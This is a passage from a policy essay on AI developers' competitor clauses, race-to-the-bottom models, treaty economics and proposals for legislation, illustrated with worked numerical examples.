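If a safety promise lapses whenever one rival is careless, that rival decides how careful everyone else has to be. This is the main objection to competitor clauses that remove duties, and critics raised it as soon as OpenAI published one.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the clause the day after it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing an update that no law required.

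Six months later, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) made the argument in more detail. At least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) seemed to compare their models' risks with those of rivals' models. Williams and colleagues feared that a single defector could cause the others to lower their safeguards all at once, and that standards could also slip gradually if each company made small reductions that looked harmless on their own. They found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

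Anthropic's 2026 rewrite drew similar criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that it was no comfort for Anthropic to be as responsible as "the least responsible major rival". That is too harsh for the whole policy, which includes some unconditional promises, but it is nearly true of the duty to match careful competitors, because a single careless competitor can end that duty. Mowshowitz also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

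### How three developers can fall together

Suppose four developers protect their models at levels 10, 8, 6 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 6.5. The three more careful developers each have a clause that lets them fall to one level above the least protective rival. If all three use it, they drop to 3 and the average falls to 2.75. All three have kept their word, and each can truthfully say that its safeguards are more protective than the fourth developer's.

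The developer at 2 has changed nothing and may never have promised anything. If it now drops to 1, the other three may drop to 2, so a drop of one by a single developer can lower the group's total by four. An improvement by the developer that started at 10 would have no such effect on the others. New competitors also tend to lower the minimum. If developers' levels were distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 10, the lowest of four would average 2 and the lowest of nine would average 1.

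A clause like this allows a developer to lower its standards but doesn't require it to. The developer might keep its safeguards because its customers want them or because it takes the danger seriously. But in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a firm always gains by being careless. The fear of breaking a promise may be all that holds it back, and the clause removes that fear.

The result depends heavily on the wording.

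| What the clause allows or requires | Levels afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A drop to one step above the least protective rival | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.75 |
| A drop to one step above the median rival | 7, 7, 6, 2 | 5.5 |
| Increases only | 10, 8, 6, 2 or higher | At least 6.5 |
| A drop to one step above the least protective rival, for six months in every two years | 3, 3, 3, 2, then 10, 8, 6, 2 | About 5.6 over the two years |
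| A drop only with proof that total risk will not rise | Between 3, 3, 3, 2 and 10, 8, 6, 2 | 2.75 to 6.5 |

If each promise depends on the **median rival**, the developers at 10 and 8 can fall to 7, because each has a median rival at 6. The developer at 6 has a median rival at 8 and can't fall. One careless developer therefore does much less damage, but two would undo this protection. If the levels were 10, 8, 2 and 2, each careful developer's median rival would be at 2, and both could drop to 3.

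A clause that only adds duties can't lower a developer's standards, but developers might choose a low starting point because they have such a clause. If the three careful developers had started at 3 and promised to go higher only when all their rivals did, they would still be at 3. Anthropic's general upleveling clause avoids this problem because one better rival is enough to trigger it. If the three had clauses of that kind and could implement the best safeguards, they would all rise to 10, and the average would be 8.

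A temporary exception loses the benefit of its time limit if the developer can renew it for as long as its rival stays careless. OpenAI's clause includes no date on which its old requirements would return.

**Proof about total risk.** If total risk depended only on the least protective developer, all three could show that dropping to 3 was harmless. But if every weakly protected model added to the danger, none could drop. OpenAI's condition is looser than strict proof because it forbids only a *meaningful* increase in overall risk. If a 2 percent increase doesn't count as meaningful, three companies that each made one a month would double the risk in about a year, after 35 increases. Measuring every change against the original level of risk, rather than the latest level, would prevent this.

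### A race in which nobody promises anything

Standards can also fall without a competitor clause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

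In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

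*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Lowering enmity (*e*) to 0.5 would cut the five-team risk in the top row from 60 to 20 percent. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

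Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. A team that didn't know its rival was so close would have had less reason to lower its safety level.

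This model supports the critics' claim that competition erodes safety, but it doesn't show that standards sink to the level of the least careful team. The leader responds only to the team in second place, so a reckless team far behind has no effect on it. A clause tied to the least protective rival could therefore lower standards further than the race alone would.

The model also leaves out most of what might stop teams from cutting safety. Each team chooses its safety level once, there is a single winner, and nobody can punish a rival, sign an agreement or lose customers after an accident. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out differences in enmity and uncertainty about rivals. But they suggested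 that in a longer race each team would cut its safety a little in response to the others, which they called a ratchet effect.

### What newer models add

Some recent work reaches similarly bleak conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe does not affect each developer's decision about when to deploy, because the developer is harmed equally whoever causes it. That leaves only the fear that a rival will deploy first. This reasoning is weaker if waiting would make the catastrophe less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) studies how a fixed pool of industry resources is divided between safety and speed. It finds that splitting the industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed, much as adding teams usually does in the 2013 model.

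Fudenberg and Koh give more reason for hope. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, but the leader advances only to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. It then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader does this to protect its own profits. When the risk is high enough, a leader will hold back even while its rival races, so one reckless competitor doesn't control everyone's behaviour.

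Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The conclusions probably differ because teams in the 2013 model act once and use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep changing their speed and can also use information to respond to a rival that pulls ahead. Developers make many decisions over several years, which fits the newer model better, although a sudden breakthrough could make the older one more relevant.

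People do seem to copy careless rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also encouraged unsafe play. But a safe choice by the opponent also made players more likely to switch to safety. These results are modest evidence about how companies would handle a shared catastrophe, because they came from exploratory analyses after the experiment's main hypotheses had failed, and because a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player.

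### Do the conditions prevent a slide?

Defenders of competitor clauses can point out that OpenAI's is much stricter than the one in the four-developer example. It applies only if the careless rival has a model with High or Critical capability, so a developer far behind the frontier wouldn't count. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's, a condition meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

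These are real constraints, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that the chief executive can reject the recommendations of OpenAI's safety advisers or make a decision without them, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. They concluded that the framework guarantees no safeguards. Almost any voluntary policy would fail that test, but the finding matters here because the person who judges the rival's conduct also answers for the company's commercial success.

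Publicity probably deters the first company more than the ones that follow. The first to announce weaker safeguards would face bad press and angry employees, while the third could cite two precedents. The law might deter companies more consistently. Williams and colleagues note that a company that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then weakened its safeguards would have trouble arguing in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Because a public acknowledgement would help the plaintiffs, companies have a good reason not to use the clause, but also a reason to weaken safeguards without mentioning it.

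### Would a firmer promise have lasted?

Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A company that made the promise for appearances would abandon it once it became burdensome. He also thought that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the rewrite, is similarly skeptical of such promises and could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies "renege as soon as the bill comes due" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

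Even an unreliable promise can be worth having. Suppose a developer promises to stay at level 10 whatever its rivals do, but has a 70 percent chance of giving in and dropping to 3. Its expected level is 5.1 (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3), compared with 3 if a clause lets it drop straight away. The calculation leaves out Karnofsky's concern that promises that are hard to keep put pressure on a company to declare its models safe. If that pressure leads to worse testing, it could cancel the benefit. OpenAI's halts to training in 2026 count against the strongest form of his prediction, at least for short pauses, but nobody has tested it for a pause lasting a year.

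Karnofsky had another reason for changing the policy early. He thought that if Anthropic had waited until the old promise became inconvenient and then used its escape clause, other developers would have learned that they could scrap their commitments without consequences. He preferred the message a principled revision would send. But rivals could draw much the same lesson from a revision, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new transparency measures.

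### Is a stated exception more honest?

Many critics accept that stating an exception openly is better than breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later. Oliver Habryka, another critic, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise.

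They objected to what Anthropic had gained in the meantime. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the apparently firm commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but conceded that many of the company's statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He said he was one of the employees who had shown poor judgement.

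A clearly worded exception would have avoided that problem, but the objection about incentives would remain, because three developers could still drop to level 3 by announcing it openly. Public anger may also encourage weaker promises. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the commenter thought had never taken safety seriously. If companies notice this, they can best protect their reputations by promising very little.

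### Evidence that would show a slide

No public record yet shows a frontier developer removing a working safeguard because a particular rival lacked it. Anthropic's rewrite comes closest because the company cited competition as a reason, but the rewrite weakened only promises about future safeguards. Google DeepMind has moved partly in the other direction. According to Williams and colleagues, it deleted the sentence that made adopting its own protocols depend on other companies, though it may still relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

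A convincing case would need a written requirement that predates the rival's release, a decision that named the rival as a reason for lowering it, and evidence that protection became weaker in practice. For example, a company might turn off a filter against biological misuse after a competitor released a similar model without one. The timing alone wouldn't be enough, because companies also remove filters that block too many harmless requests. OpenAI's public acknowledgement and Anthropic's risk reports should contain much of this evidence, if the companies follow their own rules.

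To show that the least careful developer had lowered safety standards across the industry, the evidence would have to include several companies that weakened their safeguards after that developer's releases, even when their closer competitors had stayed careful. Companies with clauses that let them remove safeguards would also have to have weakened theirs more than similar companies without such clauses. If both groups weakened their safeguards equally, competition would be the more likely cause, and rewriting the clauses would do little to stop it.

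## The case that voluntary agreements need rewards, penalties or law

Better wording won't help much if a developer does best by staying out of the agreement. Economists have studied this problem mainly through environmental treaties, because a country that refuses to sign still benefits when others cut pollution, and no court can make it join. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even without outside enforcement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that such agreements do little good when many countries share the problem.

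### Why three developers stay and ten don't

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose ten developers each choose whether to be careful. Being careful lowers a developer's own payoff by 8, but it also reduces the danger, which raises every developer's payoff by 3, including its own. A developer that is careful alone gets −5 (3 − 8), so without an agreement nobody is careful and everyone gets 0. Members of an agreement do whatever is best for the members as a group, while outsiders remain careless.

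| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they give up) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 66 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 88 |
| 9 | 19 | 27 | 198 |
| 10 | 22 | none outside | 220 |

An agreement among three firms is stable. If one leaves, the other two give up, because they would get −2 each by carrying on, and all ten firms get 0. An outsider would lose by joining, because it would get 4 instead of 9. But an agreement among four is unstable, because a firm that leaves gets 9 instead of 4 while the other three carry on. Larger agreements are all unstable too. If all ten firms are members, one can leave and get 27 instead of 22.

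It's unclear which three firms would join, since each would rather be outside. In a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett suggests that this is less of a problem when the parties differ, because some gain more from joining than others. In his own example, ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut, and members cut more as their number grows. Again only three stay in the agreement, and they achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

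Large agreements can hold, but mostly when their members gain little from them. Suppose each careful firm gave every firm only 0.85 instead of 3. If one of ten careful members left, the other nine would each get 7.65 at a cost of 8, so they would stop being careful too. All ten would therefore stay, but each would gain only 0.5. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves more generally that the more there is to gain from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it.

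Repeated dealings help less than they did with two firms. Suppose the others punish a cheat by being careless until it has been careful alone for one period, during which each of them gets 3. In a group of ten, they could get 22 each by forgiving the cheat immediately, so they probably would, and the cheat knows it. The threat is believable in a group of three, where immediate forgiveness would give them only 1 each, but not in a group of four, where it would give them 4 each. The limit is three again, however patient the firms are.

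This argument assumes that firms will renegotiate whenever they would all gain by it. A firm that cared about its reputation for toughness might carry out the punishment anyway.

Barrett also found that keeping countries in a treaty is harder than making them comply with it. At worst, a cheating member behaves as it would if it had left, so a threat that deters leaving also deters cheating, but only if the other members can detect the cheating.

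Unlike countries, AI developers can sign a contract that a court will enforce, where the law allows them to cooperate. Their agreement then doesn't have to be self-enforcing. In the ten-firm example, damages of more than 5 would stop a signatory from breaking its promise, but they wouldn't affect a firm that never signed.

### Why broad agreements tend to ask little

A treaty can gain nearly universal membership if it requires very little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that nearly every country had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and compliance was perfect, but the convention didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in 1997, did set limits for industrialised countries. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous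 accounting rules before they would ratify it. Their participation allowed the agreement to survive, but the concessions weakened it.

Penalties can also weaken an agreement, because countries that might face them bargain for easier obligations. Under a compliance scheme for the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next period unless it got a looser limit, which would cancel the penalty. A developer that writes its own safety framework could avoid a penalty even more easily, because it can loosen its limits without anyone's agreement.

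VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction as a choice between "broad but shallow" and "deep but narrow" agreements, and says that climate negotiations have since borne it out. The White House accord, which six rivals and suppliers signed without agreeing on penalties, looks closer to broad but shallow.

A shallow agreement may still be the better choice. In the ten-firm example, three careful firms produce a total gain of 66. A modest safeguard adopted by all ten would match that if each firm gained 6.6, less than a third of what full care would bring. Barrett later relaxed the usual assumption about rationality and argued that countries will often do better with a treaty designed so that everyone joins. A shallow agreement compares less well if its safeguard does nothing about the worst dangers.

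### What would hold all ten

A firm that joins gives up 8 and gains 3 from its own care, so it loses 5 if the others would have carried on without it. A benefit for members or a penalty on outsiders must therefore be worth at least 5 to each firm to keep all ten firms in the agreement. A developer that worries less about AI needs a larger inducement. If it values each firm's care at only 0.5, it loses 7.5 by joining.

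A penalty that deters every violation never has to be imposed, but a reward has to be provided to every member for as long as the agreement lasts. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) surveys several ways to change countries' incentives, including trade restrictions, side payments and rules on minimum participation. Each of these has a rough equivalent for AI.

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It bans trade with non-members in chemicals that damage ozone and in products that contain them. The threat of the ban was enough, so members never had to impose it. Barrett thinks countries believed the threat because the ban would also stop production from moving to non-members, which gave members their own reason to carry it out. Conditions were also unusually good. The damage was serious, replacements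 were fairly cheap, and the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones.

For AI, the closest equivalent is access to computing power. Chipmakers and cloud companies could refuse to supply developers outside an agreement, or governments could ban such sales. Access could easily be worth more than 5, since a frontier developer can't train models without chips. But a chipmaker that turned away a customer would lose money, so the threat is hard to believe unless a government backs it. The threat would also do little to a developer that made its own chips. Amodei already wants export controls to keep advanced chips from China, but he wants them in order to slow Chinese developers while American ones take more care, not to persuade Chinese developers to join an agreement.

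In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Because the tariff would be the same for every product, nobody would have to measure each product's emissions. Governments could do something similar by buying AI systems only from developers that had joined a safety agreement, and they would not need to judge each model separately. But a developer would still stay outside if government contracts were worth only 2 to it.

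Barrett has doubts about blunt penalties of this kind. They have to be severe to work, but more severe penalties are usually less believable, and countries that consider them unfair may retaliate. Governments would face the same difficulty with AI. A defence ministry that depended on a model from a developer outside the agreement would be reluctant to give it up for the agreement's sake.

A minimum-participation rule works like the signing threshold in an assurance contract. Kyoto had one, and Barrett says it did little to change behaviour. If such a rule required all ten firms and only nine joined, those nine could get 19 each by dropping the rule and going ahead. The tenth might refuse to join because it expected the others to do this. A regulator could make the rule more useful by attaching a reward, such as lighter reporting duties once eight of the ten have joined. Members would then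 have a reason to recruit the others, although it seems unfair to deny a careful company the reward because its rivals refused to join.

Members could also pay reluctant parties to join. When the tenth firm joins the other nine, it loses 5 and each of the nine gains 3, or 27 in total. Any payment between 5 and 27 therefore leaves all ten better off. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid developing countries' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. But once firms expect payment, each would prefer to be the one that holds out for it.

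Rewards for joining an agreement can include information as well as money. Security agencies and leading developers could tell members about attempted thefts, newly discovered weaknesses in software and ways to fix them. This information is easy to share and could be very valuable to a smaller company. But withholding it from an outsider would make that company's models easier to steal, which could endanger everyone. Offering the information as a reward for joining therefore works better than threatening to withhold it.

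*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a law requiring every developer to carry insurance could in effect force them all into a shared system of self-regulation, especially if they insured one another. The insurer would set the safety conditions. Developers might earn more if the system prevented an accident that turned the public against AI. The law would still be needed, because a careless company could otherwise go without insurance.

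### The EU Code as an inducement

The EU's Code of Practice shows how a government can reward companies for signing a voluntary text. The European Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more questions.

The companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

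So many companies probably accepted the Code's costly duties because they had those duties anyway under the Act, and not only because signing reduced their paperwork. Meta refused the Code but is still subject to the Act, which provides for fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Act therefore removes most of the advantage of staying outside the Code, and signing makes it somewhat easier to comply. If the Commission had offered the same rewards without the law, far fewer companies would probably have signed.

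The Code is good evidence that inducements can work alongside a law, but weak evidence that they can replace one. It also suggests that developers will accept only the parts they like if they can, as xAI did.

### Punishing only those who promise

An agreement could punish only companies that sign and then break it, leaving others free not to join. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of two teams racing for a large prize. In each round, a team develops either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which is faster and has no cost. A team that wins by developing unsafely may suffer a disaster that destroys its gains. Over time, teams tend to copy the strategies of more successful ones.

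In the main examples, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Teams would then do better overall if they all developed safely once the chance of disaster passed about 33 percent, but unsafe development still tends to spread until the chance reaches about 78 percent. Between those two figures, unsafe development succeeds for a single team but leaves the group worse off.

In Han and colleagues' model, teams can promise each other before they start that they will act safely. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that wants a partner but can't find one acts unsafely. If a team breaks its promise, its partner can slow it down, but this also slows the partner. In another version, an outside institution punishes teams that break their promises.

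The results depended on the risk of disaster. When it was low, teams that openly refused to promise were the most common. When it was in the lower part of the range between 33 and 78 percent, teams that kept their promises and punished those that broke them did best. At higher risk, most teams were safe without promising anything. But some promise-breakers survived if punishing them slowed the punisher just as much. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results, provided it was effective.

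This gives some support for reciprocity. Teams that refused to promise faced no penalty, but teams that kept their promises acted unsafely when they met a team that had refused, so refusing brought no advantage over a careful rival. Combining a conditional promise with a penalty for breaking it worked better than punishment alone.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) examined penalties and rewards in the same kind of race, but without these promises. Han and colleagues objected that punishing every unsafe team can discourage useful innovation when the risk is low. They preferred to let each team choose whether to accept the rules, because a regulator may not know how high the risk is until people are already using the technology.

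That conclusion depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the team that took the risk loses its gains. If an AI disaster harmed everyone, a company that openly refused to promise anything could do as much damage as one that lied. The number of companies also matters, because a promise-keeper with one rival can adjust its behaviour to that rival, but if ten firms shared one risk, taking less care against an outsider would also endanger the other members.

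People may also respond less to penalties than such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the maximum chance of a setback, faced by winners who had always been unsafe, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players in the 90 percent group were no more careful than those in the 60 percent group. A fine is not quite the same as a chance of a setback, but this result is a reason not to expect too much from larger penalties alone.

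### The argument for legislation

Developers competing for the same customers may need a very large incentive to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much safety three racing developers would need to gain before each accepted a further month's delay. In the main scenario, a month would have to lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by 0.083. If one rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because none would fall behind the others. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for about nine-tenths of the 0.083.

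These numbers follow from an assumed racing speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. If the chance is 25 percent, the racing developers' requirement is about 7 times that of the common rule, not 33 times. In both cases, a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

The paper finds one alternative to a binding rule, which is for all developers to publish their discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead of the others, and they would slow to the same pace that a common rule would set. But companies would be tempted to delay publication or keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. A government would probably have to enforce immediate publication too.

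Amodei still believes in the race to the top, but he doesn't think it is enough. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote in November that even if most companies are safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He had already asked for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His five principles for legislation go further:

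1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
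4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way to do this would be to require a waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In the ten-firm example, a law like this removes the option of staying outside. It applies whether or not each developer thinks care is worth 8, and careful firms no longer lose customers to careless ones. The fourth and fifth principles matter most here because they limit the race itself.

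Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the regulations. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, supports him on both points. He adds that liability isn't enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the largest risks less than smaller ones.

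Karpf is more suspicious of leaving any of this to the industry. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that legal pressure, he expects companies to win over their evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and thinks an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

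Karpf was writing in September, when Amodei's plan relied more on companies coordinating with one another. The November principles would give the government power to block models, which answers part of his objection. But Karpf also objects to AI companies designing their own regulation, and that still applies to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive. He notes that the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold developers responsible for harm, so governments needn't wait for a new law.

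A new American law may take a while. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on safety. Even a strict American law wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei proposes combining such a law with export controls and better security. These measures may preserve the American lead, but they don't make Chinese models safer.

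### Starting without the government

Developers who want restraint don't have to wait for Congress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's call for a slower pace. That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

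Sacks had spent the day arguing that a slowdown would help America's adversaries catch up, so he probably wasn't hoping that the companies would accept his challenge. The challenge is still fair to anyone who says that progress is too fast while continuing at full speed. But a developer that is reluctant to go first may still be sincere. In the ten-firm example, a firm loses 5 by being careful alone and gains 22 if a law makes everyone careful, so it can honestly want the law and still refuse to act without it.

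A small group could do better. Three firms in that example gain 1 each without government help. A single developer's restraint can also be useful, even if the developer loses by it. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of the three developers slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow a little too, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only about a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three, but it is large for one company. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that developers will sometimes take such steps, at least for a few weeks.

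Voluntary action by some firms can also change who wants a law. Once three of the ten firms are careful, a law covering everyone would raise the payoff of each of those three from 1 to 22. The other seven already get 9 each from the three firms' efforts, so each would gain 13 from the law, rather than the 22 it would have gained if no firm had started. Those seven would still be better off with the law, provided they took the danger seriously, but they have less reason to seek it quickly. Any of them that thinks the danger is small will oppose the law whether or not its rivals have already slowed down.

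## Is overall safety set by the least careful developer?

Amodei has warned that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. He is assuming that the industry is a weakest-link case, meaning it is only as safe as its least careful member. Anthropic similarly wrote that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If they are right, a careful company's standards achieve little while any rival stays careless. That is roughly true of some dangers from AI but quite wrong about others.

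### Three ways that separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that a community's supply of a shared good was the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other cases, in which the supply equals the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). He illustrated the weakest link with a flat island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its coast. If the sea gets over one dike, it floods the whole island, so the height of the lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected. The best-shot case applies when one person's success is enough for everybody, as when several laboratories look for a cure for the same disease.

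People neglect a shared good less when its level depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) than when it depends on the sum of contributions, and they neglect it most when it depends on the largest (the best-shot rule). A citizen who neglects the lowest dike floods his own land along with everyone else's. Under the best-shot rule, a laboratory can do less work on a cure if it expects another to find one. Harrison and Hirshleifer found strong support for this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

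The weakest-link rule produces worse results when members of a group want different levels of protection. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security. Suppose one company, acting in its own interest, would choose a protection level of 8 and another would choose 3. Under the weakest-link rule, the best stable outcome is 3, because the first company gains nothing by going higher alone and the second would not follow. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines the result. Under the other two rules, the party with the highest ratio makes the effort and the rest free ride.

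Many real cases fall between Hirshleifer's rules, which Cornes (2007) treats as the extremes of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations. In a weaker-link situation, raising the lowest effort helps most, but raising higher efforts also helps.

### When each developer could lose control of its own model

Suppose five developers each run some risk of losing control of a model badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Four are careful and have a risk of 0.1 percent a year each, while the fifth has a risk of 5 percent. If their failures are independent, the probability that all five avoid catastrophe in a given year is 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 94.6 percent, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 5.4 percent.

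The table shows how the total changes with the developers' standards. The last column assumes the opposite extreme from independence, where any flaw that defeats a safer developer also defeats every riskier one.

| Each developer's yearly risk | Total if failures are independent | Total if flaws overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.4% | 5% |
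| Four at 0.1%, one at 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Four at zero, one at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three at 0.1%, two at 5% | 10.0% | 5% |
| Five at 5% | 22.6% | 5% |

If failures are independent, the careless developer accounts for nearly all the danger. Halving its risk would cut the total to 2.9 percent, while making the other four developers perfectly safe would cut it by only 0.4 percentage points. A government with time to inspect only one company should inspect the careless one.

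But the careless developer gives a careful one almost no excuse to lower its standards. If one of the four careful developers falls to the worst level, the total rises by 4.6 points, to about 10 percent. The same lapse would add 4.9 points if every rival were careful, so the careless rival reduces the harm from the lapse by only about 5 percent.

These risks combine almost by simple addition, much like the efforts in Hirshleifer's sum. But a developer can't make up for a rival's dangerous model by being more careful, as someone building a wall can make up for a lazy colleague by working harder. It can remove only the 0.1 percent that it contributes.

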